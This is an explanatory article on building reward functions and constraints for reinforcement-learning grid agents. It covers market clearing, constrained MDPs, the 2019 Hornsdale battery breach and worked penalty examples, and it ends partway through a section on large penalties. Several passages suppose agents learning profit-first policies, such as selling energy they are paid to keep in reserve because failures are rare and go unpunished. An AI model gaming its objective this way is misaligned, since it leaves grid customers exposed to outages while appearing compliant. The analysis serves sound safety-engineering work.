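# Encoding rare reliability constraints in reward functions for market-facing grid agents

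## Grid reliability, electricity markets and learning agents

A market-facing agent is a computer program that bids into an electricity market, or dispatches power plants and batteries, and earns or pays market prices. Researchers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. The reward is usually based on money, such as a battery's hourly profit or the fuel bill of a fleet of plants.

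Grids also depend on reliability constraints, the requirements that keep supply secure, such as holding spare capacity or keeping power lines within their limits. Some affect daily operation, while others matter only in a stress event, a rare condition such as the sudden failure of a large plant or extreme demand. An agent can neglect these rare constraints for months without penalty. Training on average profit can therefore produce a profit-first policy, one that raises profit or cuts cost by neglecting a reliability constraint. Designers have tried several ways to include the rare constraints in the agent's objective.

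### Why grids carry spare capacity

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations and batteries must always supply as much power as consumers draw plus what the lines lose as heat. When a large plant fails, the generators in other plants slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. If nothing replaces the missing power quickly, protective equipment cuts off customers to save the rest of the system.

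Operators guard against this by paying for reserve, which is capacity kept ready to deliver power if something fails. According to Grid United's *Energy Markets Primer* (2024), utilities at first each held their own excess capacity to replace power lost in an unexpected shutdown or to meet a jump in demand. This was expensive, so neighbouring utilities built lines between their systems and pooled their reserves.

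Power lines have limits because current heats them. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) explain in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark they designed with European grid operators, that prolonged overloads can permanently damage a line and force its disconnection. The power it carried then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Operators therefore plan for the system to withstand the failure of any single component, a rule called N-1 security. To meet this rule, lines carry less than they could in every hour and some plants hold back output, although no such failure occurs in most hours.

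Power plant outages are common. In the area of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, about 16,300 megawatts (MW) of generation was out of service on average in the peak hours of 2025, according to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). Forced outages for plant maintenance or trouble made up about 5,000 MW of that. An operator can schedule around a plant it already knows is down, but it needs reserve for a plant that fails between one schedule and the next.

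### How a market clears, and who decides what

In much of the United States, owners of power plants and batteries sell electricity through auctions that a system operator runs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees most of these markets, and its public guide, *RTO in America*, gives an example with three plants. Plant A can produce 600 MW and bids $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), Plant B can produce 300 MW and bids $100, and Plant C can produce 150 MW and bids $150. The operator accepts the lowest bids until they cover demand, and the highest accepted bid sets the price for everyone. When demand is 500 MW, only Plant A runs and the price is $50. At 825 MW, A and B both run and earn $100 per MWh. At 975 MW, all three run and earn $150.

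In the same example, the energy auction does not secure the supply by itself. If Plant A failed in the cheapest hour, when demand is 500 MW, B and C could supply only 450 MW, leaving a 50 MW shortfall even if both could start at once. The $50 price does not reflect this risk. Operators therefore buy reserve separately, as one of several "ancillary services". Four of the six operators under FERC also run capacity markets, which pay plants, in some cases three years ahead, for being available.

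Real auctions must respect the lines too. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, a suite of simulated grid tasks for reinforcement learning, write the auction as an optimisation problem. Slightly simplified, it reads:

minimise Σ βᵢpᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = D, 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ mᵢ, and the flow on every line within its limit

Here βᵢ is the bid price of plant i, pᵢ is the output the operator assigns to it, mᵢ is the maximum output it has offered, and D is demand. When a transmission line is full, cheap power cannot reach every place, so prices differ by location. Most trade happens a day ahead, which gives large plants time to start. A real-time market then corrects for outages and forecast errors, typically every 5 to 15 minutes.

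The system operator clears the auction, tells each unit how much to produce, and is responsible for the security of the whole grid. A generator's owner chooses the bid and maintains the plant. A battery's owner chooses one set of prices for charging and another for discharging, and in California may also set upper and lower limits on the stored energy. FERC approves the rules for most of the country, and the state's own utility commission approves them for most of Texas. Ferris (2026) points out in *Markets and Pricing* that when every participant maximises its own profit under such rules, the result is a non-cooperative game.

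Research agents can act as generating companies or as the grid operator. In one PowerZooJax task, five generating companies bid for profit. In another, a single agent acts as the operator, switching 54 generators on and off to minimise cost. Both tasks have financial objectives, but only the operator is itself responsible for reliability.

### What a battery earns

Most large batteries in California can discharge at full power for up to four hours. CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025) describes how they buy electricity at midday, when solar power is plentiful and cheap, and sell it in the evening. Consider a battery with 100 MW of power and 400 MWh of storage that loses 5 percent of the energy when charging and 5 percent when discharging. Filling it takes about 421 MWh from the grid, and emptying it delivers 380 MWh. If the owner buys at $20 per MWh and sells at $60 per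 MWh, one full cycle earns about $14,400 before accounting for wear.

The other main source of income is reserve services. For frequency regulation, a battery follows a signal that arrives every four seconds. For spinning reserve, it mostly stands by, and its owner is paid whether or not it is called on. Battery owners in California once preferred these services, partly because they avoid the deep cycles that wear out cells. The state's fleet has since grown larger than these services require, and in 2024 it earned nearly 82 percent of its market revenue from energy. Australian batteries similarly earned AU$52.8 million from price differences in the second quarter of 2026 and AU$4.8 million, or 8.3 percent of the total, from frequency services, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year*.

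The battery earns income from both energy sales and reserve commitments, using the same stored energy. A megawatt-hour sold at seven in the evening cannot back a reserve commitment at eight.

### Reinforcement learning with one battery

Suppose a learning agent runs the 100 MW battery. Every five minutes it receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the situation: the time, the current price, perhaps a forecast, and the state of charge, which is the energy stored as a share of capacity. It then picks an action, the power at which to charge or discharge. A simulator works out the next state. For the battery, Pan and colleagues use this rule:

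new state of charge = old state of charge + (Δt / E) × (η₁ × charging power − discharging power / η₂)

Δt is the length of the step, E is the storage capacity, and η₁ and η₂ are the charging and discharging efficiencies. The simulator clips the result to the battery's upper and lower limits. Discharging at full power for five minutes delivers 8.3 MWh and lowers the state of charge by about 2.2 percentage points. At a price of $60 per MWh, the reward is $500. Charging for five minutes at $20 per MWh gives a reward of about minus $167.

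An agent that looked only one step ahead would never charge. Training instead improves the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the simulation and here could be a day of 288 steps. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent has learned for choosing an action in each situation. Over thousands of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high totals more likely.

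In one PowerZooJax task, a small grid that powers a data centre, the learned policy charged the battery during the first two hours of the day, when power was cheap. It discharged through a morning price peak above £100 per MWh, recharged at midday and cycled again in the evening. The policy learned this schedule from a reward that combined energy use, operating cost and carbon emissions. A duty that was missing from both the reward and the simulator's physics would not have affected the schedule.

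### Budgets for safety

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives duties a place of their own. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history. At each step t the simulator returns a reward rₜ and, separately, a safety cost cₜ, a number that counts or measures constraint violations. The agent's problem is then:

maximise R(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b

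The sums run over the steps of an episode. E is the expectation, the probability-weighted average over all episodes the policy could meet. The discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later steps count for less, and b is the cost budget, the most safety cost the policy may incur on average. A task with several constraints has a cost and a budget for each. Pan and colleagues keep reward and cost separate in every task so that violations are not hidden in the overall score.

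A budget of this kind limits the average and nothing else. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out, it is no guarantee that each single run stays within b. A stricter-sounding demand limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

P(cₜ > 0 at some step t) ≤ δ

The strictest form allows no violation at any step: P(cₜ > 0) = 0 for every t. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes these forms and several others, and shows how some imply one another.

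The demands can accept different policies, as an invented example shows. Suppose a battery incurs a safety cost of 1 for every five-minute step in which it fails to deliver reserve it has sold. Over 1,000 days, the policy "Long" fails on one day for a full hour, or 12 steps, while the policy "Short" fails on 12 separate days for one step each. Both have an average cost of 0.012 per day, so without discounting, any budget that allows one also allows the other. The chance of a day with a violation is 0.1 percent under Long and 1.2 percent under Short, so a limit of 0.5 percent allows Long and rules out Short, although Long has the worse outage. The zero-violation demand rules out both.

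Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a limit on average cost is not equivalent to a limit on probability, though it can imply one if the cost is well chosen. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violating steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues also use. Keeping the expected number to at most 0.005 therefore guarantees a probability of at most 0.5 percent. The limit on the expected number is cautious, because it would reject Long, which easily meets the probability limit.

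Safety costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every run has zero cost. Setting the budget to exactly zero therefore prohibits any safety cost. Marchesini and colleagues note that most grid requirements must hold at every instant, but that common training methods handle accumulated costs more easily. They therefore express the requirement to meet demand and keep the grid connected as an accumulated cost with a threshold of zero.

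In practice, researchers estimate these quantities from a finite number of simulated runs. A duty that matters only after a plant failure adds nothing to the measured cost in runs where no plant fails.

### Constraints that bind daily and constraints that bind rarely

A constraint binds when it changes what the agent can do or what follows from its action. A battery's energy limits bind every day. For example, an empty battery cannot sell, however high the price. An agent that trades on the daily price cycle runs into these limits in almost every episode and loses money immediately if it plans badly, so it needs no special instruction to respect them.

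A battery that sells reserve has to deliver it only after a plant trips. If the battery has already sold the reserved energy, it collects both the reserve payment and the energy revenue on every day without a trip, so it earns more on those days than a battery that held its reserve. The loss comes when a plant trips, and because trips are rare, averaging over all days shrinks it.

Daily profit can conflict with rare reliability needs even without learning agents. CAISO's real-time software looks only about one or two hours ahead, so when prices rise early in the day it may discharge batteries too soon, leaving them with little charge for the evening peak. To prevent this in the summer of 2022, the operator used a temporary rule that, on days with a forecast shortfall, held batteries at a minimum state of charge until the critical hours. The rule expired in September 2023. In 2025, the market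 monitor still found that some battery capacity that counts towards California's supply requirements was unavailable during consecutive hours of tight supply. It attributed this to short discharge durations, modelling limits and the way owners bid.

A designer can sometimes replace a rarely tested constraint with one that is checked at every step. A headroom constraint does this by requiring the agent to stay ready for a stress event. For example, "after a trip, deliver 100 MW for an hour" becomes "at every step, hold enough charge to deliver 100 MW for an hour". The simulator can then record violations during normal operation. How well the substitute works depends on how accurately the designer predicts what an emergency will require.

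There are five main ways to make an agent account for a rare constraint. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation, as in RL2Grid, whose basic reward includes a weighted term for overloaded lines. The designer has to guess the weight. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the training algorithm adjusts until the policy meets its safety limit. A shield is a separate check that blocks or changes an action before it takes effect. A tail-risk objective scores the policy on its bad outcomes instead of its plain average, for instance by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. A market rule acts outside the agent by changing what the operator permits or pays for. California has such a rule for batteries that sell reserve services. Its market software will charge or discharge them, if necessary, so that they hold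 the energy those services require.

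## Hornsdale: a battery paid for a reserve it could not deliver

A battery can hold plenty of energy and still fail to deliver its reserve if a setting in its control software is wrong. This happened in 2019 at the Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia, then the largest lithium-ion battery in the world, with 100 MW of power and 129 MWh of storage. The French company Neoen owned the battery, and Tesla supplied it and helped operate it. For almost four months, the battery could deliver less than half of the emergency reserve that its operating company sold, but the market operator paid for all of it.

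The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) took the operating company to the Federal Court of Australia, which ordered a penalty of A$900,000 in 2022. A configuration error caused the breaches, and no learning agent was involved. The court treated the breaches as inadvertent and made no finding of a profit motive. The case is still useful to designers of learning agents because it documents a battery's revenue while the battery was failing to meet a reliability constraint.

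### Contingency services and the droop setting

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system and the wholesale market in eastern and southern Australia. The frequency there normally stays between 49.85 and 50.15 Hz. When a large plant or line fails and the frequency leaves this band, plants that have sold "contingency services" must push it back. AEMO bought six of these services in 2019, three to raise the frequency and three to lower it, according to the AER's *Electricity report 15* (2019). In each direction, one acts within 6 seconds, one within 60 seconds and one within 5 minutes.

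A battery's owner offers a quantity of each service. Every five minutes, AEMO decides how much of that quantity the battery should hold on standby, and pays for that amount whether or not it is used. After a failure, the battery measures the frequency at its own grid connection and changes its output automatically.

Large calls on these services are uncommon. The standard at the time allowed the frequency to be outside the normal band for at most 1 percent of any 30 days, or about seven hours, according to AEMO's *Mandatory Primary Frequency Response Rule Change Proposal* (2019).

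The droop setting determines how strongly a battery responds to a change in frequency. It is a percentage, and a lower value means a stronger response. Slightly rearranged, the formula in AEMO's *Battery Energy Storage System guide to Contingency FCAS registration* (2023) is:

change in power = (C / droop) × (d − 0.15) / 50

C is the battery's capacity in megawatts and d is the distance of the frequency from 50 Hz. The 0.15 is the deadband, the distance from 50 Hz within which the battery does not respond. The lowest droop AEMO allows for a battery of 5 MW or more is 1.7 percent. At that setting, a 100 MW battery reaches full power when the frequency is 1 Hz away from 50 Hz.

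On the mainland, AEMO uses a frequency of 49.5 Hz to rate the services that raise frequency. At that frequency, a 100 MW battery with a droop of 1.7 percent supplies about 41 MW. With a droop of 3.7 percent, it supplies about 19 MW, or 46 percent as much. This ratio is the same at every frequency outside the deadband until the battery reaches full power.

### From the update to the repair

Hornsdale's operating company agreed to a droop of 1.7 percent when it registered the battery. At 10:05 am on 23 July 2019, Tesla updated the firmware, the software built into the battery's controls, and the droop changed to 3.7 percent. These details come from a barristers' summary of the judgment, CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*. The company kept offering 41 MW at 49.5 Hz, and AEMO kept accepting the offers. By 14 November, AEMO had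 paid it A$6.43 million for contingency services, an average of about A$56,000 a day.

On 9 October, 78 days after the update, the market's largest generating unit, the Kogan Creek coal plant in Queensland, tripped while producing 748 MW. The frequency fell to 49.61 Hz (AEMO 2020). Hornsdale delivered 13.4 MW when it should have delivered 29 MW, according to RenewEconomy's *AER sues Hornsdale battery*. The droop formula gives almost the same figures for that frequency, 13 MW with the faulty setting and 28 MW with the correct one.

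Other plants contained the disturbance, and no customer lost power. In pv magazine's *Big battery breach* (2022), Georgios Konstantinou, an energy systems researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted that any setting at Hornsdale would have made a difference when more than 700 MW was lost. He added that the promised capability will matter more as coal and gas plants retire.

Reports conflict on who found the fault. RenewEconomy first wrote that AEMO noticed it in a regular audit of its payments about a month after the trip and alerted the company. A year later, RenewEconomy's *Tesla big battery fined for failing to deliver promised capacity* credited Neoen with discovering and reporting the fault. The first version fits better with InDaily's court report, *SA’s big battery operator fined over rules breach* (2022), in which the company repaid the money at AEMO's request. In both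 versions, nobody noticed the fault until after the trip. Tesla corrected the setting on 14 November, 36 days after the trip and 114 days after the update.

Soon after the repair, on 16 November, an equipment failure cut South Australia off from the other states, leaving it with too much generation and a frequency that rose to 50.85 Hz. Hornsdale went from discharging 8 MW to charging at up to 56 MW, a swing of about 64 MW, according to Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Year 2 Technical and Market Impact Case Study* (2023). With the faulty droop setting, the swing at the same frequency would have been roughly 30 MW.

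Only a few local plants could supply contingency services during those five hours. Even with Hornsdale contributing, the state ran short of services that lower the frequency, and AEMO ordered a large consumer, Olympic Dam, to cut its demand from 180 to 130 MW. The judge noted that the breaches had caused no actual loss or damage. This was partly because the October trip came while South Australia could still draw on the rest of the grid.

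### Payments, rules and penalties

The AER sued in 2021. The company admitted the breaches, and the two sides gave the court an agreed statement of facts and a proposed penalty, which Justice Anthony Besanko accepted in June 2022. The company had broken three provisions of the National Electricity Rules. The counts below come from CommBar Matters and the duties from the AER's *Contingency Frequency Control Ancillary Services (FCAS) Compliance Bulletin* (2022).

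| Clause | Duty | Extent of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9.8(a) | Comply with AEMO's dispatch instructions | 185,738 instructions |
| 4.9.8(d) | Be able at all times to comply with the latest offer | 32,602 intervals |
| 3.8.7A(l) | Offer values that represent the plant's technical characteristics | 690 offers |

The numbers are large because the market works in five-minute intervals; 32,602 of them are about 113 days, practically the whole period. Clause 4.9.8(d) is in effect a headroom constraint, but no one measured readiness in every interval, so the breaches accumulated unnoticed.

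The company returned A$3.38 million to AEMO, or 53 percent of what it had received. That share is close to the 54 percent of the service that the battery could not have delivered. The company kept about A$3.05 million for the rest of the service. The A$900,000 penalty was 27 percent of the returned money, or about a month of payments for undelivered service. An unnamed source told pv magazine that the regulator had initially sought about A$10 million, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

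When setting the penalty, the judge counted the number, seriousness and duration of the breaches against the company, along with its poor monitoring. He counted in its favour that the breaches were inadvertent and that it acted as soon as it knew about them. He also considered how hard such breaches are to detect unless providers check their own performance. For an owner who would fail on purpose, a penalty of this size would make delivery the better choice only if the chance of being caught were high enough.

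Critics thought the regulator had singled out a battery. RenewEconomy's *Regulator takes Tesla big battery to court* pointed to CS Energy, the state-owned company that runs Kogan Creek, which had paid only A$200,000 in penalties and returned A$1.3 million over contingency services it allegedly could not supply. But the regulator later pursued subsidiaries of a larger company, AGL Energy, over the same type of service. They had to pay A$6 million, according to the AER's *Annual compliance and enforcement report 2023–24* (2024).

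An earlier South Australian case involved the opposite error, a plant that reported too little capacity. During a heatwave on 8 February 2017, AEMO had to cut power to some customers because the system had been insecure for more than 30 minutes. In four submissions over the previous two days, the owner of the Pelican Point gas plant had told AEMO that 220 MW could be available on 24 hours' notice. The Federal Court of Australia declared in *Australian Energy Regulator v Pelican Point Power Ltd (No 3)* (2024) that the true figure was 320 MW. The plant had two gas turbines but did not run them together until 9 February, when AEMO directed it to. Although the shortage was obvious on the day, the penalty came seven years later. Justice Besanko again set it at A$900,000, and the company agreed to pay A$950,000 in costs, the AER reported.

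### Would a test have found the fault?

A test on the day of the update would almost certainly have exposed the wrong droop. In AEMO's registration test, described in its battery guide, engineers feed the controller an artificial frequency signal, hold it at 50 Hz for 20 seconds, then lower it to 49.5 Hz over four seconds and record the battery's output for at least ten minutes. Hornsdale would have produced about 19 MW instead of 41 MW. Reading the droop setting after the update would have been even quicker.

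A rule on stored energy, by contrast, would have missed the fault, because the battery did not lack charge.

Watching the battery in normal operation would have been less reliable. At 49.8 Hz, a correctly set Hornsdale would supply about 6 MW and the faulty one just under 3 MW. The shortfall is proportionally the same as in a large event, but the gap is small enough to overlook unless someone calculates the expected response and compares it with the actual one. Making that comparison promptly after the Kogan Creek trip could have brought the repair forward by several weeks.

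The AER now expects owners to do both. In its bulletin, it lists firmware upgrades among the plant changes after which owners should review their contingency services, and it recommends automatic alerts when a setting changes. It also asks owners to assess their plant's response whenever the frequency leaves the normal band. The AER published the first version of the bulletin in February 2022, more than two years after the Hornsdale repair.

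In the same month, Tesla and the retailer Energy Locals found a smaller fault in a fleet of home batteries that they ran as a single plant in South Australia. They had sold 1 MW of a contingency service, but when the state separated from the rest of the grid on 16 November, the fleet delivered 0.828 MW because a test had changed the frequency settings on some of the batteries. AEMO reported that Tesla then began checking every battery's settings daily.

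The rules have tightened since. In March 2024 the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes them, clarified that large batteries must not change their frequency settings without AEMO's approval. Its decision, *Clarifying MPFR for scheduled BDUs* (2024), also lets AEMO ask plants to transmit the status of their frequency controllers. In June 2026 AEMO drafted new registration guides to make checks of frequency response more accurate, according to its *FCAS Registration Guides (BESS, and Wind Farms and Solar Farms) Consultation* (2026).

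### What an agent could have learned from the revenue

Suppose a learning agent had made Hornsdale's offers during those months, with market revenue as its reward. Before 9 October, each offer would have earned the same with a droop of 3.7 percent as with 1.7 percent. The trip would not have changed this at first, because AEMO paid for the full service and recovered the excess only later. The revenue would therefore have given the training algorithm no correction in the 78 days before the trip, and probably none for weeks after it.

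The repayment would have been a poor training signal too. It was a single sum that arrived about 32,000 five-minute steps after the firmware update that caused it. An algorithm would have had to connect the loss with that update rather than with the thousands of prices and bids in between. The court's penalty came even later, almost three years after the update.

The agent might also have lacked information needed to bid correctly. The AER's bulletin describes automated bidding systems that adjust their offers to plant conditions, such as remaining charge, and to actual and forecast market conditions. An agent that does not receive the droop as an input cannot reduce its offer when the droop changes. The AER considers the risk of breaches through system error higher with automated bidding than with manual bidding, and expects staff to step in when offers do not match what the plant can deliver.

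Hornsdale's revenue did not reflect its failure to deliver, so an agent trained on that revenue would have had no reason to prefer a battery that could deliver. This inference rests on one accident, and it does not show that an agent would have chosen the weaker setting. With equal revenue, the agent would have been indifferent between the two settings, although a small saving, such as from less wear on the cells, could have led it to choose the weaker one.

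A safety cost based on readiness would have signaled the problem much earlier. If the simulator or the plant's own tests had shown the battery's true capability, the designer could have recorded the gap between offered and available power at every step. At Hornsdale that gap was about 22 MW at 49.5 Hz, and it would have appeared in the first five-minute interval after the update.

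## A worked example: a battery paid to hold energy in reserve

The penalty at Hornsdale was small and came late. An invented example with simpler numbers shows how large a penalty must be to change an agent's behaviour, and why an agent can fail to learn from a penalty even when it is large enough.

Suppose a grid operator pays a battery's owner to keep 1 MWh ready for emergencies. Each day, the learning agent that runs the battery either holds this energy or sells it, and selling earns $40 more. The operator calls on the reserve without warning on 1 day in 500, so the probability of a call on any given day is p = 0.002. If the agent has sold the energy when a call comes, the battery fails to deliver 1 MWh. The owner collects the reserve payment either way, so the payment does not affect the choice.

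### The break-even penalty

If the owner pays a penalty F for each failure, the average gain from selling is:

daily gain = 40 − pF

The gain is zero when F = 40 / 0.002 = $20,000. An agent that sells every day fails about once in 500 days and earns 500 × $40 = $20,000 in that time, so the owner profits on average from selling if the penalty is smaller. A $5,000 penalty costs the owner an expected $10 a day, so selling still gains $30 a day on average.

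This assumes that the operator notices every failure. If it noticed only half of them, the break-even penalty would double to $40,000.

The harm to customers can be larger than the penalty. Economists measure this harm by the value of lost load, an estimate of what each unit of undelivered electricity costs customers. The Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) estimated it from a survey at about $35,000 per MWh for a one-hour outage. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, recommended this figure for planning. Staff at the state's utility commission preferred $30,000, because small businesses use little electricity but have extremely high losses per unit. According to Utility Dive, the commissioners were comfortable with the higher figure.

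At $35,000 per MWh, selling the reserve gains $40 a day but causes an expected $70 of harm, so society loses $30 a day. With a penalty of $5,000, the owner still gains $30 a day by selling. Under the lower Texas estimate, society would still lose $20 a day.

The calculation treats every undelivered megawatt-hour as power lost to customers, but at Hornsdale other plants made up the shortfall. If other plants did so in more than 43 percent of calls, the expected harm would fall below $40 and selling would be better for society too.

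### Why the right penalty can be hard to learn

The break-even calculation uses the true probability of a call. A learning agent has to discover the effect of calls from the days it experiences in training, and many of its samples contain none:

- In 1,000 training days, the chance of no call is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5 percent.
- In a batch of 48 days, it is 0.998⁴⁸, or 91 percent.

If the training algorithm updates the policy after each batch of 48 days, about nine in ten updates use data in which every sale earned $40 and nothing went wrong. Those updates make selling more likely.

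Suppose the designer sets the penalty at $35,000, well above break-even, and the agent sells on all 1,000 days. It earns $40,000 before penalties. With no calls it keeps all of that, and with one call it is still $5,000 ahead. About 41 percent of such training runs will have at most one call, and in those runs selling looks profitable even though it loses money on average.

The penalties also vary greatly from day to day. With a penalty of $20,000, the daily loss is zero on 499 days in 500 and $20,000 on the other. Its standard deviation is:

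20,000 × √(0.002 × 0.998) ≈ $893

The standard error of an average over n days is this figure divided by √n. Reducing it to $10, a quarter of the daily gain from selling, takes about 8,000 days, or 22 years.

A larger penalty helps only up to a point, because it increases the noise along with the average loss. To show that holding is better by two standard errors, an agent needs roughly 10,900 days with a penalty of $35,000 and 3,100 days with a penalty of $100,000. No penalty brings the number below about 2,000 days, a period with four expected calls.

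An agent that learned only from a real market would need the 22 years, but simulating 8,000 days would take about seven seconds at the speed Pan and colleagues report for their transmission task, about 54,000 half-hour steps a second on one graphics processor. However, the algorithm needs fresh estimates as the policy changes, and separate ones for situations that differ in price, weather or state of charge. The simulator must also use the right probability of a call.

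Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse the same problem for self-driving cars. A learning algorithm improves a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy to raise the expected reward. Suppose only rare critical events contribute to this direction on average, while ordinary data add noise of similar size. If ρ is the share of critical events, an estimate from all the data then has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that leaves out the ordinary noise. With one call in 500 days, 1/ρ is 500. In the battery example, ordinary days do more harm than adding noise, because each one rewards selling.

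Training on more emergencies can reduce the problem, but the designer must choose the right events. Liu and Feng argue that training needs near misses, in which a car avoided a crash, as well as crashes. For the battery, this means including both the calls it met and the calls it failed to meet.

Some learning methods need less data when emergencies have warning signs. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) compares two ways of estimating a rare outcome under a fixed policy. Averaging over complete runs often requires a number of runs proportional to 1/(the event's probability). Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of each state from the states that follow it, so it can combine fragments of many runs that never reach the rare event. Cheng and Weare prove that in some systems, the amount of data needed grows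 exponentially with the number of states for plain averaging, but only polynomially for temporal-difference learning.

A grid often passes through intermediate states before a call, such as a heatwave followed by several plant outages. In the invented example, a call comes without warning after an ordinary day, so the agent has no intermediate states to learn from.

### What a budget of one failure in ten years permits

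Instead of a penalty, a designer could set a limit on the expected number of failures, for example one in ten years. This limit is looser than it sounds, because the operator calls on the reserve only about 7.3 times in ten years. If the agent sells the reserved energy on a share q of days, chosen at random, the expected number of failures is 7.3q. The limit therefore allows q = 1/7.3, or about 14 percent, so the agent can sell energy it is paid to hold on about 50 days a year.

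The chance of no failure in ten years is then about 37 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent.

The Lagrange multiplier λ that enforces this budget is the price the agent pays per expected failure. The budget b is one failure in 3,650 days, or 0.000274 per day, and the agent's objective becomes:

40q − λ(0.002q − b)

Each extra unit of q adds 40 − 0.002λ, so the agent does best by selling every day if λ is below $20,000 and never selling if λ is above that. Selling on 14 percent of days can be optimal only when λ is exactly $20,000, the break-even penalty. The ten-year totals give the same answer, since 500 days of selling earn $20,000 and are expected to cause one failure.

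The equivalence depends on allowing random choices. An agent that must act the same way on identical days can only always sell or never sell, and only never selling stays within the budget. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that constrained problems in general may require randomised policies. A lemma in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) states that, once these are allowed, a suitable multiplier exists whenever some safe policy stays strictly below the budget. Its proof also shows that the multiplier is at most the extra profit the best permitted policy earns over the safe one, divided by the safe policy's unused budget. Here that bound is $5.48 / 0.000274, or $20,000 again.

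A fixed penalty of $20,000 does not by itself produce the 14 percent share, because the agent then earns the same whatever share of days it sells on. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example where a fixed penalty works even less well. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while requiring sin x to stay below a limit ε. With a penalty of c × sin x, any coefficient c below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit, and any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which is far stricter than the limit requires. No coefficient gives the best permitted solution, not even the correct Lagrange multiplier. They recommend stating the limit as a constraint and using a constrained method, such as one that adjusts the multiplier during training.

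Vemula and Gajula (2026) point out in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets* that a multiplier in dollars per unit of undelivered energy also acts as an implied value of lost load. In the invented example, the ten-year budget implies a value of $20,000 per MWh. If the true value is $35,000, the budget is too loose, and the 50 days of selling cost society $1,500 a year.

The implied value depends on the agent's profit as well as the budget. If selling earned $80 a day, the same budget would imply $40,000 per MWh, even though an outage would do customers no more harm.

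### Charging for missing energy instead of failed calls

With a headroom constraint, the agent need not wait for a call to learn that it has broken its promise. At every step, the simulator records:

shortfall = max(0, 1 MWh − deliverable energy)

Deliverable energy is the energy stored above the battery's minimum level, minus discharge losses. If discharging loses 5 percent, the battery must store about 1.05 MWh above its minimum to deliver the promised 1 MWh.

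Suppose the agent pays the expected harm, 0.002 × $35,000 = $70, for each day it is short by 1 MWh. Selling then loses $30 every day, the same as its average loss under rare $35,000 penalties. The standard deviation of the daily charge falls from about $1,560 to zero, so the agent can learn from a single day that selling loses money.

The agent no longer has to learn the probability of a call, but the designer has to know it to calculate the $70. If the promise is an absolute duty, the designer does not need the probability, and any charge above $40 a day makes holding the better choice.

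The charge should also depend on when calls are likely to come. If the designer spreads the $70 evenly over the day's 288 five-minute steps, an agent that sells at 7 pm and refills by midnight pays only about $15. That is the right amount if calls are equally likely at every hour. If they all come between 7 pm and midnight, the agent has taken the full risk and should pay $70.

The result also depends on whether the charge is linear or squared. With a charge of $70 times the shortfall in megawatt-hours, selling any part of the reserve loses money. With $70 times the square of the shortfall, the first small sales cost almost nothing, and the agent does best by selling 0.29 MWh every day. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) uses a linear charge for a related reason. Its controller smooths a solar plant's output and incurs a charge whenever the battery's power reaches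 a new peak. Such peaks are rare, and a squared charge would give a negligible gradient for moderate ones.

Headroom constraints are also common in conventional scheduling. *Optimal Participation of Price-maker Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2020) requires the battery to store enough energy for the worst case, in which the operator uses all the scheduled reserve, and does not simulate calls on spinning reserve. In Pan and colleagues' transmission task, the simulator records a reserve shortfall at any half-hour step as a separate safety cost, even if no generator has failed.

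How well a headroom constraint works depends on the designer's estimate of what an emergency will require. Vemula and Gajula, who simulate home batteries that also trade at Texas market prices, estimate each home's five-hour backup need from the previous 28 days. They warn that their household data do not reproduce the unusually high heating demand of Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. A battery that met a requirement based on such data could still run out in the storm.

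The measurement must also be correct. If a faulty sensor shows 1 MWh when only 0.9 MWh is available, the simulator or control system records no violation. The rest of the equipment must work too, and its settings must be right, unlike the droop setting at Hornsdale.

If the designer raises the requirement only after a warning, the battery also needs time to charge. Vemula and Gajula tested a rule that charges home batteries to 90 percent during severe weather alerts. On data from Uri, the rule raised the share of simulated outages covered by their chosen learned policy from 69.7 to 98.0 percent. They count an outage as covered if the battery meets all the household's demand for five hours, or until power returns. But their largest battery can need four hours to charge. Of 41 events in which at least 5 percent of a county's customers lost power, only 19.5 percent followed four hours of continuous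 warning.

### How a large penalty produces an idle battery

Since a small penalty can fail to protect the reserve, a designer might choose a very large one. Suppose the battery stores 4 MWh, of which the agent may freely trade 3 MWh. If the headroom charge is $7,000 a day per missing megawatt-hour instead of $70, falling just 0.05 MWh short of the promised reserve costs $350 a day.

Early in training, an agent tries actions partly at random and often discharges the battery too far. It may learn to avoid discharging before it learns which trades are safe. Keeping the battery full and never trading avoids every penalty, but it gives up the profit from the 3 MWh that isn't committed to the reserve.

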